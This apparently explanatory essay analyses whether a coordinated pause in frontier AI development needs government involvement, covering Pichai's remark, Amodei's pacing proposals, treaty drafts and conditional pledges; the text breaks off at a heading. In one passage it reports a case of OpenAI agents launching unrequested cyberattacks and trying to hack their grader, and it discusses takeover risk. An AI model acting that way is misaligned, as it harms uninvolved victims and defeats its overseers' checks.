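# Does a coordinated pause in frontier AI development need governments?

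## Pichai's remark and what the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A pause would stop the training or development of models above some level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Most proposals need several competing companies to stop together, and people disagree about whether the companies could manage that by themselves. On 31 March 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he saw no effective way to coordinate a pause without governments.

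Pichai made the remark on the technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), hosted by Kevin Roose of The New York Times and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Roose asked whether Google would join. Pichai replied that the specifics were not clear to him: "How would you do something like that, right, today?" Roose suggested that he could "send an email to your engineers" announcing a six-month break. Pichai objected, "But if others aren't doing that. So what does that mean?" Roose called this a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. Pichai then said that, to him at least, "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved."

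Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, reported the exchange in Fortune the same day. The headline is accurate, but Pichai did not dismiss the letter. He liked its spirit, saw it as a conversation starter and wanted more thought about the details. Earlier in the interview he had spoken warmly of the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where leading biologists discussed voluntary frameworks for recombinant DNA research, so he saw some value in self-restraint. In May 2023 he wrote in the Financial Times that international cooperation "will be key" (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*). Three years later, back on the podcast for Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), he said that the companies "all have to avoid race conditions" as they near human-level AI, but he did not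 say who would ensure this.

### The letter he was answering

The letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

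The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to begin immediately, last at least six months, be "public and verifiable," and include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." The labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee.

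In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the day of the Pichai interview, the Future of Life Institute's staff explained that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale. They said that only "a very small pool of actors" could train models "more powerful than GPT-4". They conceded that this phrase had no exact meaning and suggested applying the pause to training runs above some threshold of total computation. They also believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by every lab would relieve that pressure.

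Pichai and the institute therefore agreed about the nature of the problem but differed over when governments should get involved. The signatories wanted the companies to try first, with governments stepping in if they failed, whereas Pichai thought the companies could not succeed without governments.

### What a pause would stop

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. Developers train models on thousands of specialised chips, mainly those designed by Nvidia and by Google, whose chip is called the TPU. The data centres that house them need large supplies of electricity. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and other data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data a little better. A run can last for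 months. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples and on graded attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions, writes software and uses tools. The developer then tests the model and releases it. Some developers offer the model only through an app or a paid connection to their own machines, while others publish the parameters as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

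Alphabet, Google's parent, put $51.4 billion into AI capital spending in the September quarter of 2026 alone, according to MK's *Google's Alphabet posts first revenue and profit miss in four years*. The hardware used for training also has to earn money. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, says in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that labs must balance "serving with training", where serving means answering users' requests. A company that paused development would still use its data centres to serve users, so an inspector could not confirm a pause by looking for idle machines.

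Few companies develop frontier AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, as the four biggest labs. Meta also builds advanced models. In China the developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have released many of their models with open weights. Pichai told Hard Fork in 2026 that the leading labs each have their own pre-training cycles, which "may not exactly match up". This makes a pause awkward to schedule, because on any starting date one company will have just finished a run while another is halfway through an expensive one.

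A pause like the one in the 2023 letter would halt the big training runs and little else. Companies could still buy chips, run small experiments and improve their methods unless the agreement covered those activities too, and a developer that did all this for six months might make up much of the lost progress soon after the pause ended. This loophole is probably larger now than in 2023, because AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A limit on the size of training runs would not stop companies from using finished models for that research.

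### Three confusions to avoid

Roose's email to the engineers would have produced a unilateral pause, which a company keeps whatever its rivals do. Google could have done this without a government, but Pichai doubted whether it would achieve anything. His remark about governments concerns a coordinated pause, which each developer keeps because the others do. Anthropic has expressed a similar doubt about stopping alone, saying it would "change who the front-runner is". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this statement via a newsletter.

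Downes was commenting on an essay of the same name by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which has led to a second confusion, between pacing and pausing. Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve while training continues. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed this and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The heads of the other three big labs endorsed Amodei's direction within hours, in September 2026, but this did not mean they endorsed a pause. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which has been working on pacing, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible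 and then negotiate an international slowdown.

Evidence about pacing applies only partly to a pause. Each company gives up less by pacing, so companies might keep a pacing agreement but break a pause. However, a pause is simpler to define. "No training runs above this size" is a clearer rule than a limit on how fast capabilities can advance, because someone must first choose how to measure capabilities.

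It also matters whether a pause covers training or release. Hassabis has proposed something for each, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. He wants developers to share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and labs to coordinate a slowdown if major risks come to light. The 30-day check can delay a product, but the developer can still use the finished model in-house, including to build the next one. The 2023 letter and the question here are both about training.

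### Five jobs for a government

"Getting governments involved" could mean at least five different things.

1. A government can permit competitors to agree. Competition law restricts deals between rivals, and a joint promise to hold back better products may fall foul of it. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". An antitrust waiver, which is legal permission for such an agreement, would be one form of support.
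2. A government can check compliance, by sending inspectors or demanding records. Amodei would start with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside a company. Anthropic has committed itself to admitting them and wants governments to require the same of its competitors.
3. A government can punish defection, meaning a breach by one company while the others keep their word. Fines or the loss of a licence could make cheating unprofitable.
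4. A government can restrain outsiders at home. A company that never signed owes the signatories nothing, but it must obey the law of the country it works in.
5. A government can bargain with other states, whose developers are beyond the reach of its own laws.

A government can do any one of these without the others, or be present and do none of them. In September 2026, Pichai and other executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that created neither enforceable standards nor a regulator, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026).

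Pichai is right if a pause requires even one job that only a government can do. Private substitutes are easy to imagine for some of the five jobs. Companies could hire the evaluators, and each could put up a large deposit that it would forfeit for cheating. A chip supplier could refuse to sell to companies outside the pause. Google, which sells TPUs to competitors including Anthropic, is in a position to do this, though refusing might raise competition-law problems of its own. Permission is harder to replace because no private body can waive the law, though it is unclear whether the companies need a waiver. Bargaining is harder still, because American and Chinese companies might conceivably sign an agreement but could not bind their governments to respect it.

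### What it would mean for a pause to work

Pichai did not say what he meant by "effectively". On the narrowest reading, a pause works if the participants comply. But his worry about what "others" would do also covers companies that never joined, so a stricter reading requires that outsiders do not overtake the participants during the pause. The Future of Life Institute's staff argued in 2023 that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but that argument does not apply to a longer pause. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that the lead American companies hold over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

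The most demanding reading is that the time gained must reduce the risk. A pause that every developer joined and obeyed could still fail this test if nobody learned anything useful while it lasted. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal would have failed in this way. In his view, its supporters could not answer the question "What would you do with the extra time?" because the models of the day were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

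How much a pause needs governments depends heavily on which of these standards it has to meet. If half a dozen companies stop for six months and the only test is whether they comply, they might need only evaluators they all trust and some confidence that the agreement is legal. If the aim is to hold back the whole frontier for years while researchers solve alignment, somebody has to deal with the Chinese government. Pichai's remark is much easier to defend for the long pause than for the short one, but Roose had asked him about the short one.

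### What would prove him wrong

Pichai's remark is that a pause can be effective only if governments take part, so a single effective pause without them would refute it. A pause that failed despite their help would be consistent with the remark, because Pichai never said that governments were sufficient. Such a failure would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause, but it bears on a different argument, that a pause fails with or without governments.

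The remaining outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem. If governments take part and the pause holds, the companies might still have managed without them. If companies try alone and fail, as Pichai would expect, they may have failed for some other reason, such as a badly drafted agreement. Pichai's "no way" means that a pause without governments is impossible, and a lack of successful attempts can't prove that, since few people may have tried.

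It is more useful to count a government as involved only when it does one of the five jobs for the sake of the pause. Every contract relies on courts, and if that counted as involvement, Pichai's remark would be trivially true of almost any agreement. Threats are harder to classify. Berkowitz suggests that the companies' public turn towards safety in September 2026 may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. If companies paused for that reason before any legislature had passed a law, and would have kept training without the threat, then fear of the state did the job of punishment, and the case supports Pichai even though no official signed anything.

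## The case that only governments can make a pause hold

People who think a pause needs governments disagree about how many it needs. Some argue that the government of the country where the leading developers work must write and enforce the rules, because each company can gain by breaking a private agreement. Others agree but add that developers abroad would continue anyway, so one government is not enough. The fullest recent case for national rules comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company would have to obey them. He wants pacing and opposes a pause, but most of what he writes about the role of governments would also apply to a pause.

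### Amodei's three steps

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development during 2026. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei already described AI as an existential risk but thought slowing it down was basically impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back.

In September Amodei gave two reasons for his new view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack into the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.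 The victims would mostly be people who had never dealt with the company responsible, which is a standard reason for regulating a dangerous industry.

His plan starts with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has agreed to admit and which he wants governments to impose on its competitors. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models, including those still in training. Evaluators inside Anthropic can reassure OpenAI that Anthropic is keeping its word, but they tell Anthropic nothing about OpenAI. A company without that assurance about its rivals has less reason to keep its own promises.

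Next, Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He asks governments mainly for legal permission, which he says some forms of coordination need. That leaves room for companies to arrange other forms alone, so his position in September was less categorical than Pichai's in 2023. By November, however, he was summarising the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, which gives governments a much larger role.

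Global coordination would be a matter for governments from the start. The United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, especially China, and Amodei warns that compliance would be hard to verify. He also wants Washington to keep its export controls on advanced chips sold to China. American negotiators would then be asking China for restraint while keeping its developers short of hardware. The shortage would give the negotiators leverage, but it would also give Beijing reason to suspect that their real aim is to hold China back.

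Amodei does not insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others. The only step Anthropic could take by itself was to admit evaluators, and a commitment by one company does not coordinate anything.

### Five principles for a law

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into a request for Congress to make the whole industry slow down, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei based the proposal on five principles.

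1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally. A model can misbehave, or thieves can steal it, long before the company puts it on sale. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure for this, so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret.
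3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, on the model of bank supervision.
4. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency would set thresholds of capability. If a model reached one without a matching improvement in safety and security, the agency could stop the company from training or deploying it.

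The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. If each model shortens the time needed to build the next, researchers could eventually have no time to study one model before its successor arrived. A compulsory wait sets a minimum interval between models. Even if AI cut the time needed to build a model to nothing, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. But the wait does not limit how large each improvement can be. The law would also need a good definition of "significantly more capable", or a company could advance by many small steps that never triggered the wait.

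Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thinks the whole industry should wait two or three months, but his own company has so far imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, which by the same arithmetic would allow 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and from the race between the labs. Amodei calls it an experiment that he may extend, and says that even a limited delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he also suggested Anthropic would not wait alone while competitors passed it. This is fairly good evidence for the national version, because if a company run by an advocate of waiting will not wait two or three months alone, less enthusiastic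 companies probably won't either.

For the fifth principle, Amodei considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development or block models whose safeguards had fallen behind their capabilities. He is open to both but prefers blocking models because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A blocked company can start again once it has improved its safeguards, whereas a limit on compute slows companies however careful they are. Johnson reports that Amodei would like new legislation to let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

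In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He rejects a general stop that would apply to everyone, whatever the state of their safeguards. But a rule that forbids a company to train a model until its safeguards catch up is in effect a pause for that company. If several leading companies reached the same threshold at about the same time with inadequate safeguards, the agency would produce a coordinated pause without any company having to trust another.

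Parekh, in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), says that combining testing with thresholds comes close to a licence to train. He considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and notes that it received the least attention. An agency with this power could check compliance, punish breaches and restrain any domestic company that had refused to join a voluntary agreement. A private association could do some of the checking, but it could not give orders to non-members.

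Amodei also discusses a less direct form of compulsion, letting victims sue. He wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable even if they have obeyed an AI law, but he does not think liability is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, arguing that the incentives are misaligned. A court can award damages only after the harm is done, and a company can pay no more than it owns. A company faces the same bankruptcy whether it risks ruining one city or the whole world, so lawsuits are least effective at deterring the most dangerous risks.

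Amodei also argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That may be good policy, but with more than one government enforcing his plan, a developer could be ordered to stop in California but not in Texas. For a pause to hold, the federal minimum would have to be strict enough that developers gained nothing by moving to another state.

### Penalties and bans

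Some of Amodei's critics want more state power than he asks for. A few days after the September essay, Karpf (2026) took up the comparison with bank supervisors in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He points out that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that they have influence because banks can face heavy fines. He argues that the same monitoring would fail without the threat of fines.

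Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check, while evaluators who earned as much would owe their salaries to people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron until an accounting scandal destroyed both.

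The Enron case supports only part of his argument. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, and Andersen failed anyway. Enron was also paying the firm large consulting fees. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Likewise, a legal duty for AI companies to admit evaluators, which Amodei now asks for, would not be enough to meet Karpf's objection. The law would also have to settle who appoints and pays the evaluators, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

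Karpf's broader charge is that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. This was overstated even in September, when Amodei was already calling on governments to bind other companies, and it is harder to defend now that he wants an agency able to stop a training run. Karpf is more convincing when he says that the proposals suit Anthropic. A law requiring every company to admit evaluators would burden Anthropic least, because it has already admitted them. This is a reason not to let Anthropic write the law, though it doesn't make the law a bad one.

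Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. On 3 September 2026, nine days before Amodei's first essay, they announced a forthcoming bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Common Dreams reports that the bill would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the restrictions, and that a company that illegally developed superintelligence would lose the right to do business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

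Under Amodei's law, companies could go on training unless an agency intervened, so a slow or understaffed agency would mean less restraint. But under the Sanders bill, nobody could develop advanced AI until the regulator was ready, so delays would prolong the pause. That would give companies a strong interest in helping to set up the regulator, and perhaps in keeping its rules weak.

The law's effect would also depend on its definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, if somebody could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The wording about human performance is so broad that a court could plausibly find that it covers some models already on sale. The permanent ban would then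 apply to most of what the temporary pause was meant to cover.

The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so even its sponsors do not think an American law would be enough.

### Why one government may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, did not sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. He explained why in Time magazine a week after the letter's date. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little. He expected that if anybody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and he thought learning to build one safely could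 take decades. If he is right, the world would be in almost as much danger after a six-month pause as before it.

Yudkowsky wanted states to ban large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. States would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every such chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. Companies could not do any of this, because they can promise not to train models themselves but have no power to forbid anyone else, such as an army, from doing so.

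Several people have since tried to put such a ban into legal form. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out an early draft that borrowed principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025, Yudkowsky's institute published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely, which they expect could take decades.

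Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. The plan starts with these two countries because most frontier development happens there and because together they could draw in or pressure nearly everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

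Like Yudkowsky, they would limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, so the treaty would have prohibited training either one. People could keep using existing models.

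To enforce the limits, governments would find the AI chips that companies already own, track new ones as they left the factory and send inspectors to check how the chips were being used. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a small hidden cluster could not break the main ban quickly. But it could reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week.

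Limits on computation get weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the 10²⁴ limit after about fifteen months. After five years, a legal training run could match one that once needed more than 200 times as much computation. A single discovery can also sharply reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

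For this reason the draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to detect violations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would still allow work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since the limit on chips would otherwise have to keep falling until it covered ordinary home computers.

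If a state refused to join, members would first point to the benefits of membership, which include security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, they would stop exporting AI chips and chip-making equipment to it, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. If they found that the state was still working towards superintelligence, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues don't specify these means, but compare them to past interventions against violators of arms-control agreements. Their wording is milder than Yudkowsky's but does not rule out force.

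The treaty's terms are strict because Scher and colleagues think misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody is close to knowing how to prevent it. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that researchers could solve the problem in a year or two, would need much less strict terms. The argument for including China does not depend on these views, because a six-month lead is short even for a modest pause.

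Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He sees the risk that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first as a reason not to pause and to keep restricting China's supply of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, and they think this loss is justified because an AI that nobody can control would be as dangerous to its makers as to their rivals. Which position is stronger depends partly on how likely the first superintelligence would be to obey whoever built it, and on whether each government could detect cheating by the other.

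Anthropic has moved partway towards the international version of this case. In June 2026 it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or even pausing AI development, citing treaties on medium-range nuclear missiles as a rough precedent. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. The best-known treaty of that kind, signed in 1987, was between the American and Soviet governments, not the companies that made the missiles. Each government sent inspectors to the other's bases.

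Demis Hassabis has set the broadest condition of any laboratory head for supporting a pause. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support one if he knew every other company and every country would pause too, and he said he thought so. On these terms, Google DeepMind's support depends on governments, because no group of companies could deliver the participation of every country. The promise also commits him to little, since he would not have to do anything until all the others had agreed, and a single refusal would release him. Still, he accepted that a pause could be desirable, which Amodei denies.

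### What both versions assume

Both arguments depend on the claim that competition is stronger than the companies' own reasons for restraint. Amodei offers some evidence against this. He believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. If a halt to training could spread in this way, the case for compulsion would be much weaker. A halt seems unlikely to spread like this, because a company gives up little by copying a testing policy but would give up its next model by copying a halt.

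They also assume that companies will not believe one another unless someone with legal powers can inspect them. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register of chips because the Americans and the Chinese would suspect each other of hiding some. The assumption is less clearly true of a few companies in one country, which hire each other's staff, share some suppliers, and might accept an evaluator they had chosen jointly.

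Even if everyone could see a breach, Karpf would expect a company to break a pause whenever it stood to gain more than it would lose, and he thinks only the state can make the penalty large enough. This overlooks that the other companies could end the pause as soon as one cheated, leaving the cheater with only a short head start. How well this would deter cheating depends on how quickly the others noticed and how valuable a head start is, and recursive self-improvement may be making head starts more valuable.

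Both versions also include the claim that a single developer outside the agreement could ruin it, but they differ on where that developer is likely to be. An American law is enough if every company able to catch up during the pause is subject to it, but a treaty becomes necessary once a foreign company can catch up. More companies could catch up during a longer pause.

Finally, governments would have to be willing to act, and to act soon enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a whole day to say hello. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that delay would make it harder to enforce as more chips spread around the world. Even if Pichai is right that a pause needs governments, there would be no pause if they did not act in time.

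## The case that companies can coordinate without being made to

On the weekend when Amodei published his first essay, members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep them in session so they could act on AI. The companies moved faster. By Berkowitz's account, Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, and Altman and Hassabis had followed by the evening. Praising an essay is much easier than stopping a training run, but a few executives can reach an agreement in days, while a law may take years. That speed matters if, as Scher and colleagues think, delay makes a pause harder to enforce.

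Many of these executives also know each other well. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which Musk helped start, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Some have become friends and others have feuded, but they could begin talks without needing introductions.

Shortly before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company favored working with other frontier labs with or without government support, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). He also wanted international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". In the same post he called for mandatory national safety requirements, so he probably saw private coordination as a first step rather than a substitute for law.

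Another reason Musk prefers companies is that they understand the technology. He doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is fit for release. He says competitors could find the problems if they had a week or two to examine it, and that they "have an incentive to keep the others honest". They would also have an incentive to exaggerate the problems and delay a rival's product, so Musk's scheme would need somebody neutral to settle disputes.

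### When cooperation pays

The fullest argument that competitors might restrain themselves predates the current alarm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when it would be rational for AI companies to keep investing adequately in safety, knowing that a rival could get ahead by spending less. They doubted that national regulation would be enough, because regulators know too little about the systems, react slowly, and may drive companies abroad.

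Their model has two companies, each of which can cooperate or defect. Applied to a pause, cooperating means stopping and defecting means carrying on. Suppose one company values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 8 | 4 |

The company does best if both pause and worst if it pauses alone. If *p* is the probability it gives to the rival pausing, then pausing is worth 10*p* on average and continuing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. The company therefore has reason to pause without being forced to, provided it is fairly confident that its rival will pause too.

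Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely. The first is trust, which raises *p* in this calculation. The other four change the payoffs. Cooperation becomes more attractive when both sides gain more from it, when a company loses less by cooperating alone, when it gains less by exploiting a cooperative rival, and when a race would be worse for everybody. If pausing alone were worth 2 instead of 0, for example, the company would need only a 50% chance that its rival would pause. If instead the company came to see the race as more dangerous, and valued it at 1 rather than 4, it would need only a one-in-three chance.

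An executive who believes that racing could end in catastrophe has less to lose by trusting a competitor. Companies can therefore make a pause easier by publishing alarming evidence about their own models, provided that their rivals believe it. For this reason, Askell and colleagues recommend spreading accurate beliefs about the risks. They also recommend joint safety research, openness to outside scrutiny, and rewards for good behaviour, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. Openness works best if companies increase it in small steps, so that no single step offers much reward for cheating.

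But if continuing while the rival paused were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would do better by continuing whether or not it expected its rival to pause, and no amount of trust would help. Askell and colleagues say cooperation is usually easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. They also warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round, with less time for retaliation, and that the problem gets worse when the leading companies are close together. Both warnings apply more strongly in 2026 than in 2019.

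The cooperation they discussed was also milder than a pause. Companies would keep competing, but not by skimping on safety. A company would give up much more by pausing, so it would be more tempted to defect.

Askell and colleagues' best example of self-regulation involves a government regulator, which weakens the case for doing without governments. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants, generally has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. Companies did most of the work, but Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear body's better reputation may be due to its agreement with a federal regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

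### A promise that binds nobody until everybody signs

A company that fears pausing alone can promise to pause only if the others do. A pledge of this sort might read:

> For six months, we will not start any training run above the agreed size. The six months begin the day Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have all signed, and end early if any of the four breaks this pledge.

If only three of the four companies sign, the pause doesn't take effect and all four can carry on training. Each company can therefore sign without having to trust the others, and the first to sign is no worse off than the last. This removes the worst outcome in the table, at least at the signing stage.

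The pledge works even on the company that values continuing alone at 12. That company would never pause on trust, because it would rather continue while its rivals pause. But refusing to sign would cancel the pause for everyone. Once the other three have signed, it must choose between a pause by all four, worth 10, and a race, worth 4, so it should sign. Any company that prefers a pause by everyone to a pause by no one has a reason to sign, however little it trusts the others.

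Once the pledge takes effect, though, the same company is tempted to train in secret and get the payoff of 12. The clause that ends the pause after a breach limits that gain, but only if the other companies find out quickly. So a conditional pledge solves the problem of who goes first, but not the problem of cheating.

If an agreement takes effect only once every party on a list has joined, each of them has a veto, and a long list can stop the agreement altogether. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force. Hassabis's condition at Davos, that every company and every country must join, would require the longest possible list. But if the list is short, each company left off it can use the pause to catch up.

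Meta shows how hard it is to decide which companies must sign a pledge before it takes effect. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected a coordinated slowdown, and Huamani quotes him as saying that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a pace that lets it train safely. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, likewise wants each company to pace itself and sees no need for new laws. Their approach involves neither governments nor coordination. If Zuckerberg means what he says, a pledge that requires Meta's signature would never take effect, and the other four companies would have to decide whether they could risk pausing without Meta.

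OpenAI made a different sort of conditional promise in 2018. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is generous, since OpenAI would give up the race rather than pause. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious and close enough, which makes the promise much harder to check than a pledge tied to four signatures.

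### A pause that starts with a failed test

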